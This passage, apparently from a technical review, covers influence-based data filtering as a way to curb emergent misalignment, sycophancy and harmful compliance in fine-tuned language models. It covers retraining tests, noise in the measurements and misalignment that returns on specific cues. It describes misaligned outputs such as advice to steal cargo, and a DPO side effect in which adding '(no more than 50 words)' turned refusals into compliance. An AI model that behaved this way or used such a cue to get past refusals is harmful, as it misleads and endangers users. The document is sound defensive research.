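| Full dataset minus the least influential examples | Checks that the ranking works in both directions |
| Clean version of the dataset | Shows how low the rate can realistically go |
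| Clean version plus the removed examples | Checks that those examples can cause the behaviour |

The benefit of the filter is the difference in effect between removing examples by score and removing the same number at random. Quirke and colleagues made this comparison when they attributed a 7-billion-parameter model's knowledge of hazardous biology to individual tokens. Removing the most influential 10% of tokens raised the model's loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

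Deleting random examples is not quite a fair baseline for deleting concept groups, because removing any whole subject changes the mix of topics, even if the subject is unrelated to the unwanted behaviour. A better test would also compare the results with those from deleting randomly chosen concept groups of about the same total size, and from deleting the same number of high-scoring single examples. Kowal and colleagues' test of concept removal, described earlier, included neither comparison.

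If removing the least influential examples makes the behaviour less common instead of more common, the ranking may reflect something other than influence, such as the length of the examples.

Adding the removed examples to clean data can show that they cause misalignment even when removing them has little effect. Suppose two batches of examples can each cause misalignment. Deleting only one changes little because the other is still there, but adding either batch to clean data would reveal its effect. A developer who sees no improvement after filtering can use this test to tell whether the filter chose the wrong examples or missed others that teach the same thing.

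Filtering shrinks the dataset, so the retrained model gets fewer weight updates and may misbehave less for that reason alone. Repeating some of the remaining examples keeps the number of updates constant but gives those examples more influence, so it makes sense to run the test both with and without repetition.

The test questions should differ from those used to calculate the scores, because the filter may remove only the examples that affect those questions and leave the broader behaviour intact. The retrained models also need a test of general ability, because a filter can appear to work by making a model less able to give coherent answers.

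### Chance differences between training runs

Two fine-tuning runs on identical data produce different models, because the adapter starts with random weights and the training examples are shuffled. The differences can be large. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 ten times on a dataset that included harmless biographical answers matching Hitler's life. When they told the models to be funny when role-playing, some never called themselves Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time.

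Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that attribution should predict the whole spread of outcomes across training runs. Some training examples drastically change this spread without necessarily changing the average. Filtering could likewise lower the average misalignment rate but still leave an occasional run with a high rate, so it helps to report every run as well as the average.

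Randomness in training also makes scores look worse than they are. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for this. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the predicted effects and the true average effects of different subsets. If researchers average $R$ training runs for each subset, the correlation they can expect to measure is

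$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance between runs on the same data divided by the variance between subsets. They estimated $\lambda$ at 3.43 for a small image classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2. A true correlation of 0.5 would therefore appear as 0.24 for the classifier with one run per subset, and as 0.39 with five. For GPT-2 it would appear as 0.42 and 0.48. Adding more subsets would not remove this error.

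The number of answers also matters when comparing misalignment rates. Suppose a model gives 440 answers and 45% are misaligned. If the answers are independent, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points. For the difference between two such models it is about 3.4 points, so a five-point improvement could easily be due to chance. With twelve models on each side, the standard error from sampling answers falls to about one point, but differences between training runs add to the total error.

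Pairing the runs can reduce this noise. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test in which each model trained without one example was paired with one trained on the full data, using the same starting weights, order of examples and division into batches. The test covered only 50 removed examples, with 50 random seeds for each, but it took 2,550 training runs.

### Filtering bad advice

Paulo and colleagues ran the most thorough retraining test of filters for emergent misalignment. All their filters removed individual examples, so the results do not show the effect of removing whole concept groups.

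They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers and education, each with 5,900 examples. For every filtered version of the data, they trained twelve adapters, one for each combination of four random starting points and three orders of the examples. Each model answered 44 questions ten times, and Qwen 3 32B graded the answers. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of OLMo's answers were aligned.

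For career advice, removing a fifth of the data had the following effects.

| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random fifth | About 45% |
| Most influential fifth | About 40% |
| Least influential fifth | Almost 55% |
| Fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful | No significant change |
| Fifth that WildGuard rated least harmful | About 47% |

The two influence rows differ by almost 15 points, which is good evidence that the scores measure a real effect. Paulo and colleagues use this gap to compare methods in most of their experiments. But a developer who wants to reduce misalignment benefits only from removing the most influential examples, which accounts for about five of the 15 points. The filtered model still gave misaligned answers two times out of five, because all its remaining training data was bad advice.

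Misalignment fell gradually from the most influential tenth to the least, which shows that the scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking. If the dataset had consisted of a few very harmful examples, a few that counteracted them, and a large group of similar examples in between, models trained on the middle tenths would have had similar misalignment rates.

The number of updates matters most for very small subsets. With 16 examples per update, the full dataset gives about 369 updates, a random 5% gives about 18, and 1% gives fewer than four. Paulo and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates, so unless they shortened this warm-up, training on 1% ended before the learning rate reached its full value. That probably explains why 1% caused little misalignment until they repeated the examples. Even with repetition, the least influential 1% barely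 raised the misalignment rate. When they removed a fifth of the data, repeating examples made almost no difference to the results, so the filter's effect there did not come from shorter training.

The result did not come from the length of the examples either. Ranking examples by length, or by the model's loss on each one, was of little or no use in predicting the effect of removing them.

Paulo and colleagues calculated their scores from answers to the same questions they used to measure misalignment. To see whether this mattered, they recalculated the scores from 22 of the 44 questions, and the results on the full set hardly changed. This was only a partial check, because the full set still included those 22. For a stronger check, they divided the questions into three types: everyday personal advice, safety, and the model's opinions and worldview. Scores based on one type also predicted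 misalignment on the others, though they predicted it slightly better on their own type.

#### What the influential examples have in common

The most influential pieces of career advice tend to be blatantly wrong. One tells a digital strategist to avoid all formal education and post randomly on social media. Another suggests explaining a career break by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years' experience, which is unhelpful but could pass for an honest mistake.

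Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, overconfidence, potential for harm, subtlety and user vulnerability. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence. But choosing training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence, so the ratings capture only part of what makes an example damaging.

An example's influence may partly reflect how well it teaches the narrow task. When the researchers trained only on the least influential fifth of the examples, the model gave bad career advice just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on the full dataset. A test of a filter should therefore measure the narrow behaviour as well as the broad one, to show whether the model has stopped generalising from the bad data or has learned less from it.

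#### When half the advice is good

An earlier section compared WildGuard and EK-FAC on an even mixture of good and bad advice. Paulo and colleagues write both that WildGuard was as effective as EK-FAC at changing the misalignment rate and that EK-FAC filtered better. Their appendix supports a small advantage for EK-FAC, where models filtered with it had slightly lower misalignment rates after the top fifth of the data was removed.

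EK-FAC had this advantage even though it left more bad advice in the data. Every example in WildGuard's top fifth was bad, compared with 96% for EK-FAC, so the remaining data were 37.5% bad after filtering with WildGuard and 38.5% bad after filtering with EK-FAC. EK-FAC seems to have removed examples that did more damage, though the difference in misalignment was small.

When much more of the data was removed, the choice of ranking method no longer mattered. Training only on the least influential fifth, or on the fifth that WildGuard rated safest, produced no misalignment. Training on a random fifth still produced a misaligned model. If a dataset has enough good examples, a developer can tolerate some ranking errors by training only on the examples ranked safest.

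### Using scores from another model

Scoring a dataset once with a small model and reusing the scores for larger ones would save a lot of compute, but the evidence from bad-advice data is discouraging.

Paulo and colleagues compared scores across models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Scores from different runs of the same model had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and some were negative for career and education advice.

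Noise explains only part of the disagreement. If two runs of one model correlate at about 0.8, dividing the correlation between models by 0.8 gives a rough estimate of what it would be without noise. A correlation of 0.6 becomes 0.75, and 0.3 becomes about 0.38. Noise alone would not produce negative correlations.

In the retraining tests, another model's scores worked better than some of these correlations suggest, but they were still generally less effective than the model's own. When the researchers filtered OLMo's data with scores from Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between removing the most and least influential examples was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. The same was true when they trained Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B. Scores from models of the same family or a similar size did not consistently work better than scores from other models. Scores could also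 transfer well from one model to another but poorly in the opposite direction.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about a different task. They trained small and large language models from scratch on ten different data mixtures. The mixtures that gave a 57-million-parameter model a low loss on a test generally did the same for a 760-million-parameter model, which took 175 times as much compute to train. With a 40-million-parameter model, the agreement became weak on two of the six tests, both of which involved answering factual questions.

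The two findings are compatible. Khaddaj and colleagues compared broad sources of text, which differ in obvious ways, and models of similar design. Paulo and colleagues ranked thousands of examples of the same kind of bad advice, so the ranking depends on smaller differences, which may affect different models differently. A small model may be good enough for choosing between data sources, but anyone filtering similar examples should score them with the model they intend to train.

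Concept groups have not had this kind of test. Kowal and colleagues borrowed only the SAE from another model, not the scores.

### Errors in the measurement

Retraining shows how filtering changed the measured misalignment rate, but that rate depends heavily on how the answers are graded. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, graded the same set of answers with different judge models and rules for applying the thresholds, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

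Using the same judge for every model avoids much of this problem, but the judge's errors can still distort the measured size of an effect. Suppose the judge detects 80% of misaligned answers and wrongly flags 5% of aligned ones. If filtering reduces the true rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 10%, the measured rate falls from 20% to 12.5%. The distortion is harder to correct if filtering also changes the style of the answers, because the judge's error rates may then differ between the two models.

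Gupta and colleagues also criticise judge prompts that express concern that the model is harmful, since this could influence the grade. Paulo and colleagues used such a prompt, but their scores did not change much when they removed the phrase. The scores also correlated at about 0.9 with those from another judge, GPT-4.1-mini. Both checks make it less likely that the results depend on a peculiarity of one judge, although two judges can share a bias.

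Training on a clean dataset will not always bring the measured rate of misaligned answers to zero. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unusual data, and the model gave misaligned answers 5.88% of the time after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on scatological material. Vetter and colleagues, however, found almost no misalignment after training on good professional advice. The clean version of the dataset should therefore resemble the original as closely as possible, ideally with the same prompts and better answers.

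Small test sets can miss rare behaviour. A model that misbehaves once in every thousand answers has a 64% chance of giving 440 answers with no bad ones. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, pointed out that even this rate would affect many people if a billion used the model.

The overall rate can also hide a change in the kind of misbehaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used 3,202 questions to test for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous advice, across eight models and 13 training datasets. They found that models with similar overall misalignment rates could differ a great deal in which behaviours had increased. A filter might reduce dangerous advice but not deception, and the overall rate would not show this.

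Domingues and colleagues' test leaves out questions on the subject of the training data, to separate broad misalignment from the narrow behaviour that the data taught. It also measures ability, coherence and refusals. Refusals matter because a filter can make a model more cautious without improving its answers. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers to 20 of 100 questions. After filtering, it refuses 50 of the questions and gives misaligned answers to 10 of the rest. Misaligned answers have fallen from 20% to 10% of all responses, but they are still 20% of the answers the model gives. The researchers trained each model only once per dataset, so some of the differences they found may be due to chance.

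### Misalignment that returns in familiar contexts

More questions and a better judge may still not be enough to detect conditional misalignment, in which bad behaviour returns when prompts resemble the bad training data.

Evans, who studied this with Dubiński and colleagues, gave Qureshi an example from the model trained on a mixture of ordinary recipes and poisonous fish dishes. When someone asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing. When the question mentioned the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. Such misaligned answers were rarer than his account suggests. With poisonous recipes making up a fifth of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the maritime question 4.3% of the time and to a question about guests at a seafood dinner party 1.4% of the time. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of these questions.

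General ability tests did not reveal the problem either. The recipe model did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Models with ordinary emergent misalignment do worse on this test, so a good score might have seemed reassuring.

Later training on good data can hide misalignment in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chat answers. The misalignment rate on the standard questions fell almost to zero. When the model was told to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high, and most of the bad answers came from two of the eight questions. That rate is still low, so the additional training clearly helped, but on the standard test alone it would have seemed to solve the problem completely.

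The study also casts doubt on the original control in which users requested insecure code for teaching. After training on that data, GPT-4.1 showed almost no misalignment on the standard questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when the prompt mentioned preparing material for a class. For GPT-4o, the rate with such prompts was only 0.3%, so the effect depends on the model.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning both shifts a model's general behaviour and teaches it to behave differently in particular contexts. Adding good data weakens the general shift but may leave much of the context-specific behaviour in place. They did not test filters that select examples by influence, but a filter that misses some bad examples leaves a mixture of good and bad data much like the ones they studied. Concept filtering could make the problem worse if it removes examples on the subjects where misalignment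 is easiest to notice and leaves bad examples on others.

Test prompts based on the training data should copy its format and wording as well as its subjects, since the cue in the coding experiment was only a template. A model trained on clean data should answer the same prompts, to show whether they cause bad answers by themselves. This works best when the developer knows what the bad examples look like, because there is no obvious way to write a prompt that would expose a kind the filter missed and nobody has noticed.

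### The cost of retraining

Running all six comparisons in the table above with twelve models each takes 72 fine-tuning runs, for one ranking and one amount of removal. With 440 answers per model, a judge also has to grade 31,680 answers. Attribution requires a gradient for every example, which takes roughly as much compute as training on the dataset once. Fitting the Hessian adds to this, but the total is still far less than the compute for 72 runs. If the developer tests the filter properly, an attribution method that needs less compute therefore reduces the overall compute only slightly.

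To save training runs, the developer can start by comparing only the full dataset, random removal and removal of the most influential examples, which takes 36 runs. The remaining comparisons are worth running if the filter does better than random removal, or if the developer needs to know why it didn't.

Vary and colleagues offer a larger reduction in training runs for tests of the attribution method itself. They train at least two models on each subset, use the differences between them to estimate the noise, and subtract that noise when calculating the correlation. In their experiments, this matched the accuracy of the usual five runs per subset with a fifth to half as many runs. Halving the error takes about four times as many runs with the correction, compared with about eight times as many under the best schedule of plain averaging that they analyse. They tested the correction on small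 models and on outputs such as loss, so a developer would need to check that it also works for misalignment rates, which come from a judge and can be close to zero.

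## Results on ordinary post-training data

Most of the tests described so far used planted data. The experimenters knew which examples were bad, so they could calculate precision and recall and check that deleting those examples stopped the behaviour. Ordinary post-training data, which turns a text-predicting model into a chat assistant, is harder to test on. Developers may notice that the model behaves badly, but no label marks the examples responsible, and there may be no small set of them to find. They can judge a filter only by retraining the model on the filtered data.

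Several studies have filtered ordinary post-training data to reduce unwanted behaviour, with results ranging from a large reduction to no effect. None of them ranked concept groups by influence and removed the top ones. Most of their filters removed individual examples, though some experiments left out all the data from particular source models.

### Keeping the safest part of a chat dataset

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the English part of OpenAssistant, the collection of human-written chats of which about 2 to 3% is toxic. They started from the base version, which had learned to continue text but was poor at following instructions. They avoided the newer Qwen2.5 because it already followed instructions well, probably as a result of extra training before its release, and that would have made the effect of fine-tuning hard to see. (One figure caption names Qwen2.5, but the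 text and the figure's own heading name Qwen2.)

Each attribution method ranked individual examples by how much they contributed to the evil trait. The researchers then fine-tuned on only the safest examples, rather than deleting the worst and keeping the rest. They measured ability with MTBench, which tests whether a model can follow complex instructions and keep track of a conversation over several turns.

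| Training data | Evil score (0 to 100) | MTBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | about 0.5 | 38 |
| Full dataset | about 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5% by vector filter | 0.8 | 67 |

The vector filter prevented about five-sixths of the rise in the evil score without reducing measured ability. It was the best method overall, even though it needs the least compute. Concept Influence did slightly worse than standard influence functions when very little data remained, but the difference was within the margin of error. It did better than them once more than 10% of the data remained.

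Keeping the safest 5% of the data doesn't require a very good ranking. If 3% of the examples are toxic, this filter works as long as they rank anywhere in the other 95%, while a filter that deletes the worst 5% works only if nearly all of them rank in that 5%. Kowal and colleagues also do not say what evil score training on a random 5% would have produced. The score rose as they trained on more data, so any small sample might have kept it fairly low.

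The harm was also small, since training on the full dataset raised the evil score by less than two points out of 100. An average of 2.3 could come from about one extremely bad answer in forty or from mild unpleasantness in many answers, and a developer would probably respond to these differently. Still, if a twentieth of a dataset teaches the desired skill as well as the whole, a developer might as well take that twentieth from the safe end of the ranking.

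### Harmful requests with a word limit

After SFT, many developers train on preference pairs, each of which has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

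Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before DPO. The chosen and rejected answers are $y^+$ and $y^-$. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, so what the model learns from a pair depends on how the two answers differ.

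Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire found an unplanned side effect of DPO in OLMo 2 7B. When they asked the model to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, it refused before and after DPO. When they added "(no more than 50 words)", it still refused before DPO but complied 95% of the time afterwards. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version. To measure the effect, they took 120 prompts of this kind from a public collection of real chatbot conversations and sampled 100 answers to each.

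To find the pairs responsible, they first had another model, Grok 4, write 8,000 harmful requests, and they added between one and three formatting instructions to each. They kept the 150 requests that drew a harmful answer only from the post-DPO model and only with the instructions. They then ran the answers from before and after DPO through the pre-DPO model and compared the average activations $a$:

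$$v = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{j=1}^{150}\big[a(x_j, y_j^{\text{after}}) - a(x_j, y_j^{\text{before}})\big], \qquad S(z_i) = \cos\!\big(v,\; a(x_i,y_i^+) - a(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

A pair scores highly if its chosen answer differs from its rejected answer in the way the model's new behaviour differs from its old behaviour. The score resembles projection difference, but uses the rejected answer in place of the model's own. Xiao and Aranguri call $v$ a probe, although it is an average difference, like a persona vector, rather than a trained classifier. Steering the pre-DPO model with $v$ made it comply with harmful requests only when a formatting instruction was present, so $v$ captured this particular behaviour rather than harmfulness in general.

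The full dataset had 378,000 pairs. The researchers changed it in three ways and repeated the DPO training each time.

| Change to the data | What it acts on | Fall in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | Single examples | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs | Single examples | 78% | Slightly more such refusals, slightly worse maths |
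| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four source models | Groups by source | 84% | No significant change in maths |

The main text reports that removing pairs did not affect refusals of harmless requests, but the appendix describes a slight increase. Removal had no noticeable effect on maths or on following instructions.

Swapping does more than deletion because it reverses a pair's effect on the model instead of removing it. Xiao and Aranguri take its success as a sign that many pairs are mislabelled, but whether a label is wrong depends on the developer's policy. For example, one of the five highest-scoring pairs contains a request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, which many developers would want a model to write.

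#### Rival methods and their cost

The two alternatives to the probe were a language model judge, which rated the toxicity of both answers in every pair, and LESS, which compares gradients. Both did better than the probe when only 3,000 pairs were removed, the smallest cut, but not when 30,000 were removed. A developer who wants to lose as little data as possible might therefore choose one of them.

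Scoring the data cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge, but the probe's figure leaves out the cost of building it. To build it, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each of the 8,000 requests, with and without the formatting instructions, from both versions of the model, and GPT-5-mini graded all 3.2 million answers. The judge graded only 756,000 answers to cover the training data, so the probe may well have been the most expensive method in total. LESS used the same 150 requests as the probe, so its real cost was also higher. Building the probe would cost much less if a developer already had good examples of the behaviour.

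#### Removing pairs by source

The largest reduction came from the experiment described earlier, in which Xiao and Aranguri dropped every pair involving any of the four source models with the largest share of high-scoring answers.

Each of the four rankings selected a different set of four models, and the 84% reduction is the best of the four results. It came from a variant of the probe that scored each pair by its closest match to any of the 150 difference vectors, instead of by its match to their average. A developer who had to choose one ranking in advance would probably get a somewhat smaller reduction. The 84% result is still the most successful group removal on ordinary data so far.

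### Pairs that share a theme and teach opposite lessons

The examples at both the top and bottom of the probe's ranking are requests for crude or explicit comic fiction, often about well-known characters. In the top examples, which score up to 0.59, the chosen answer is the story and the rejected one is a refusal. These are swapped in the bottom examples, which score as low as −0.63.

The same split appeared when Xiao and Aranguri looked for learned behaviours without choosing one in advance. They took random training pairs and random user prompts, measured how closely each pair's difference vector matched the model's change on each prompt, and clustered the results. Some clusters reflected changes in formatting or wordier greetings. Two others involved harmful requests that the model refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. The training pairs in one of these clusters rewarded compliance,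 while those in the other rewarded refusal, the opposite of what the model learned. Xiao and Aranguri do not claim that clustering alone would have uncovered the effect of the word limit.

A filter that deletes whole topics can also remove pairs that discourage the misaligned behaviour. Suppose 1,000 pairs contain requests for crude fiction, of which 600 reward compliance and 400 reward refusal, all with equally strong effects. Deleting only the 600 would reduce the push towards compliance by 600 units, while deleting the whole topic would reduce it by a net 200. If the proportions were reversed, deleting the topic would make the model more compliant. Adding up influence scores within the group gives the correct net effect, but a group with a modest total can still contain hundreds of damaging pairs.

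Bhalla and colleagues, also at Goodfire, group preference data in a way that keeps the theme separate from the lesson. They worked with Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs behind OLMo 3. Let $c_{i,g}$ and $r_{i,g}$ be the shares of tokens on which SAE feature $g$ is active in the chosen and rejected answers of pair $i$, and let $R_m$ be a cluster of related features. They calculate

$$T_{i,m} = \sum_{g \in R_m}\big(c_{i,g} + r_{i,g}\big), \qquad D_{i,m} = \frac{1}{|R_m|}\sum_{g \in R_m}\big(\mathbf{1}[c_{i,g} > \tau] - \mathbf{1}[r_{i,g} > \tau]\big)$$

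where $\tau$ is a small threshold and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. $T$ measures how much of the theme is in the pair, whichever answer contains it, so sorting pairs by $T$ puts the two kinds of crude-fiction pair in the same group. $D$ is positive if the theme's features appear more in the chosen answer and negative if they appear more in the rejected one. The average of $D$ within a group, minus the average outside it, indicates what the group teaches. Subtracting the outside average matters because chosen answers may be longer and so activate more features of every kind.

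The method produced 512 groups with a median size of 401 pairs. Its predictions of how the features in the model's answers would change after DPO had an $R^2$ of 0.9, compared with 0.58 for a related version that starts from the themes of the prompts. Grouping by feature can therefore predict fairly well what a model will learn from ordinary preference data, but preventing the model from learning it proved harder.

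### Habits that filtering did not remove

In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, which also contains the risky-finance test, Rosser and Lee had much less success with ordinary SFT data. They started with OLMo 3 7B after its mid-training, an intermediate stage of 100 billion tokens focused on maths, code, instructions and reasoning. To keep the cost down, they trained a rank-64 adapter on 25,000 examples, about 1% of the official SFT dataset.

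They picked seven behaviours that seemed to increase during SFT:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards liberal views
- giving answers favourable to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user.

For each behaviour, they ranked all 25,000 examples with a probe, a language model judge, activation-based methods and EK-FAC. They deleted the top 10% of individual examples, and in a second round the top 25%, then retrained the model and graded its answers to 100 questions. For most behaviours, no method did better than deleting the same number of examples at random. For the both-sides habit, they also deleted increasing amounts of data using the judge's ranking, and the habit declined at the same rate as under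 random deletion.

The most surprising result is that removing 10% of the examples, or 2,500, did not change how often the model told users that their feelings were valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Rosser and Lee do not say how many of those the filters removed, which would help to tell whether the filters ranked the examples poorly or the habit has other causes.

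Filtering with the probe for ethical frameworks reduced the behaviour it targeted, but apparently only because the filter stopped the model from becoming an assistant. The retrained model also scored like the mid-trained model on everything else.

The judge's prompt may have put it at a disadvantage. It told the judge to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference, hedging and failure to question the user, which have little to do with bold text. With a different description of the behaviour, the same prompt worked almost perfectly on risky financial advice, but that test was easy. The evaluation could also have missed modest effects. If each of a model's 100 answers were scored only as showing the behaviour or not, the difference between two models with rates near 50% would have a standard error of about seven percentage points.

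The other two experiments did not use rankings, so poor rankings cannot explain their results. In the first, Rosser and Lee stripped the bold markers from the training data, and the model used bold in as many answers as before. In the second, they trained only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the seven behaviours appeared anyway, though bold text and validating feelings were less prominent.

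#### The exception

The results differed for refusal, which fell after filtering with either the probe or the judge. Training on code alone did not increase refusals, but adding the top 25% of refusal examples to the coding data brought them back. This is good evidence that those examples cause the behaviour. Most developers want to keep refusals, so the result is useful mainly as evidence that filters can work on this kind of data.

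#### What the model could do before fine-tuning

Many of the seven behaviours may not have come from SFT. A mid-trained model often gives answers that drift off the question, so it can score low on a behaviour because it doesn't finish an answer. Rosser and Lee found that only 14.5% of the mid-trained model's answers were usable as an assistant's, compared with 49% after their shortened SFT and 98% for the official SFT model. They tried starting its reasoning with "Okay," and, in a separate check, counted only usable answers. This closed the gap with the fine-tuned model for most behaviours, but sizeable gaps remained for bold text, refusal and validating feelings.

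They also cut off the official model's answers just before a behaviour appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them. By this test, SFT had taught the model only to refuse requests and validate feelings. They tentatively conclude that SFT mostly brings out an existing assistant character and its habits. If so, almost any chat data will bring them out, and deleting the examples that display a habit makes little difference.

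A reader of Rosser and Lee's post replied that OLMo's mid-training already contains a good deal of data resembling the final SFT mix, which fits this explanation. Rosser and Lee had already tested this by fine-tuning a version of OLMo 3 without mid-training, which needed four times as much fine-tuning to become a coherent assistant. Filtering worked somewhat better on this version, especially for validating feelings when they removed 10% of the data, but models that scored lower on a behaviour often scored lower as assistants too.

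Another reader tried a quick replication of the bold-text experiment with an AI model's help and got different results. Removing bold from the right data reduced bolding in the model's answers. The reader also found bold in 69% of the mid-trained model's answers before SFT, while the original experiment found it in 29% before SFT and 96% after. The reader warned that the replication might have subtle errors and suspected that different questions explained some of the discrepancy. If the 69% figure is more accurate, most of the bolding was there before SFT, which would help explain why changing the SFT data had so little effect. The claim that removing bold text from the data has no effect is best treated as unsettled.

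### What separates success from failure

The successful filters mostly targeted a behaviour that the model had clearly learned during the training stage being filtered. OLMo 2's compliance with the false-information prompt rose from 0% to 95%, and OLMo 3 did not refuse unless it was trained on examples of refusal. Kowal and colleagues chose Qwen2 partly so that the model would have something to learn from fine-tuning.

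Filtering a stage's data can still fail when the model learned the behaviour at that stage. Validating feelings passed Rosser and Lee's test for a behaviour that SFT had taught, but their filters failed to remove it from the mid-trained model. Specific behaviours are not much easier to remove. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a cluster of fan fiction requests that Bhalla and colleagues found in Dolci. In the requested stories, characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The chosen answers contained the scene, and the rejected ones were refusals. The researchers removed the matching examples with a text search, which is close to removing a whole concept group, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write such stories. They then found a substantially larger cluster of the same material in the earlier SFT data. Other preference pairs that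 reward fan fiction in general may have been enough to strengthen what the model had already learned.

An advantage of preference data over SFT data is that the rejected answer shows what the chosen one adds. The results for formatting fit this. Rosser and Lee saw no change after stripping bold text from SFT data, but Bhalla and colleagues had considerable success with bold text, tables, emojis and similar features in preference data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and removed only the tokens that carried the unwanted style. This brought formatting back to about its pre-DPO level with little loss of ability, though the results varied with the tool used to select tokens. The target was less demanding than Rosser and Lee's, since any formatting the model had learned before DPO could stay. Filters aimed at one style usually reduced the others as well. Filters based on SAE features were more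 selective but removed less in total, perhaps because an SAE splits bold text into several features and each filter used only some of them.

Other behaviours in the same dataset were harder to reduce. Ai2 (2026), which built Dolci, reports that Goodfire traced a rise in harmful compliance to pairs that reward it, including some with dangerous requests presented as fiction. But when Bhalla and colleagues tried to restore refusals in four models, filtering the data did not help consistently. On average, their best methods, some of which change the training process rather than the data, also reduced three habits besides the fan fiction: flattering users who propose dubious physics theories, naming the benchmark a question comes from, and inventing links to sensitive resources. Only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and it was partial.

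#### A preference-trained behaviour that resisted filtering

The clearest evidence that filtering preference data doesn't always work comes from Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked OLMo 3 7B factual multiple-choice questions and challenged its correct answers in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. They then ranked the preference pairs in Dolci, the DPO dataset, with Xiao and Aranguri's method and removed up to 60,000 of them, nearly a quarter of the dataset. Although the behaviour was specific and came from preference pairs, the model remained about as sycophantic as it was without filtering.

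The replication differed from the original. Xiao and Aranguri ran both answers through the pre-DPO model, whereas Blank and colleagues ran one through the post-DPO model and the other through the pre-DPO model, so their direction also includes DPO's general effect on the activations. This may have weakened the ranking.

But the dataset also contained very little for a filter to find. Only 11 pairs contained a user's factual correction, and none of their chosen answers abandoned a correct statement under pressure. The sycophancy seems to come from the models that wrote the answers. In about half of the dataset, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one, and the larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic on the same test. Training on such pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. Reversing the chosen and rejected labels reduced the rate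 to 0.6%. Across 15 versions of the data written by different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

Here too, removing data by source works better than ranking individual pairs. When Blank and colleagues trained only on the other main part of the dataset, for which GPT-4.1 had picked answers from 23 models, sycophancy rose by less than half as much as with the full data. Having less data probably doesn't explain the difference, because this part had 125,000 pairs and 75,000 random pairs from the two Qwen models were enough to produce the full effect. A developer would still have to check what the model loses without the Qwen pairs, since pairing a strong model's answers with a weak one's is meant to improve the trained model's answers in general.

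The result for 75,000 random pairs is weak evidence that the cause is spread across the whole dataset, though Blank and colleagues interpret it that way. A random third of a dataset contains about the same proportion of harmful examples as the whole, and Paulo and colleagues got nearly full misalignment from a random 5% of their bad advice. A more informative check, before scoring any examples, is to train on a slice of the data unrelated to the behaviour, as Rosser and Lee did with code. If the behaviour appears anyway, deleting the examples that display it is unlikely to be enough.

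## Why a behaviour can survive filtering, and what else can be changed

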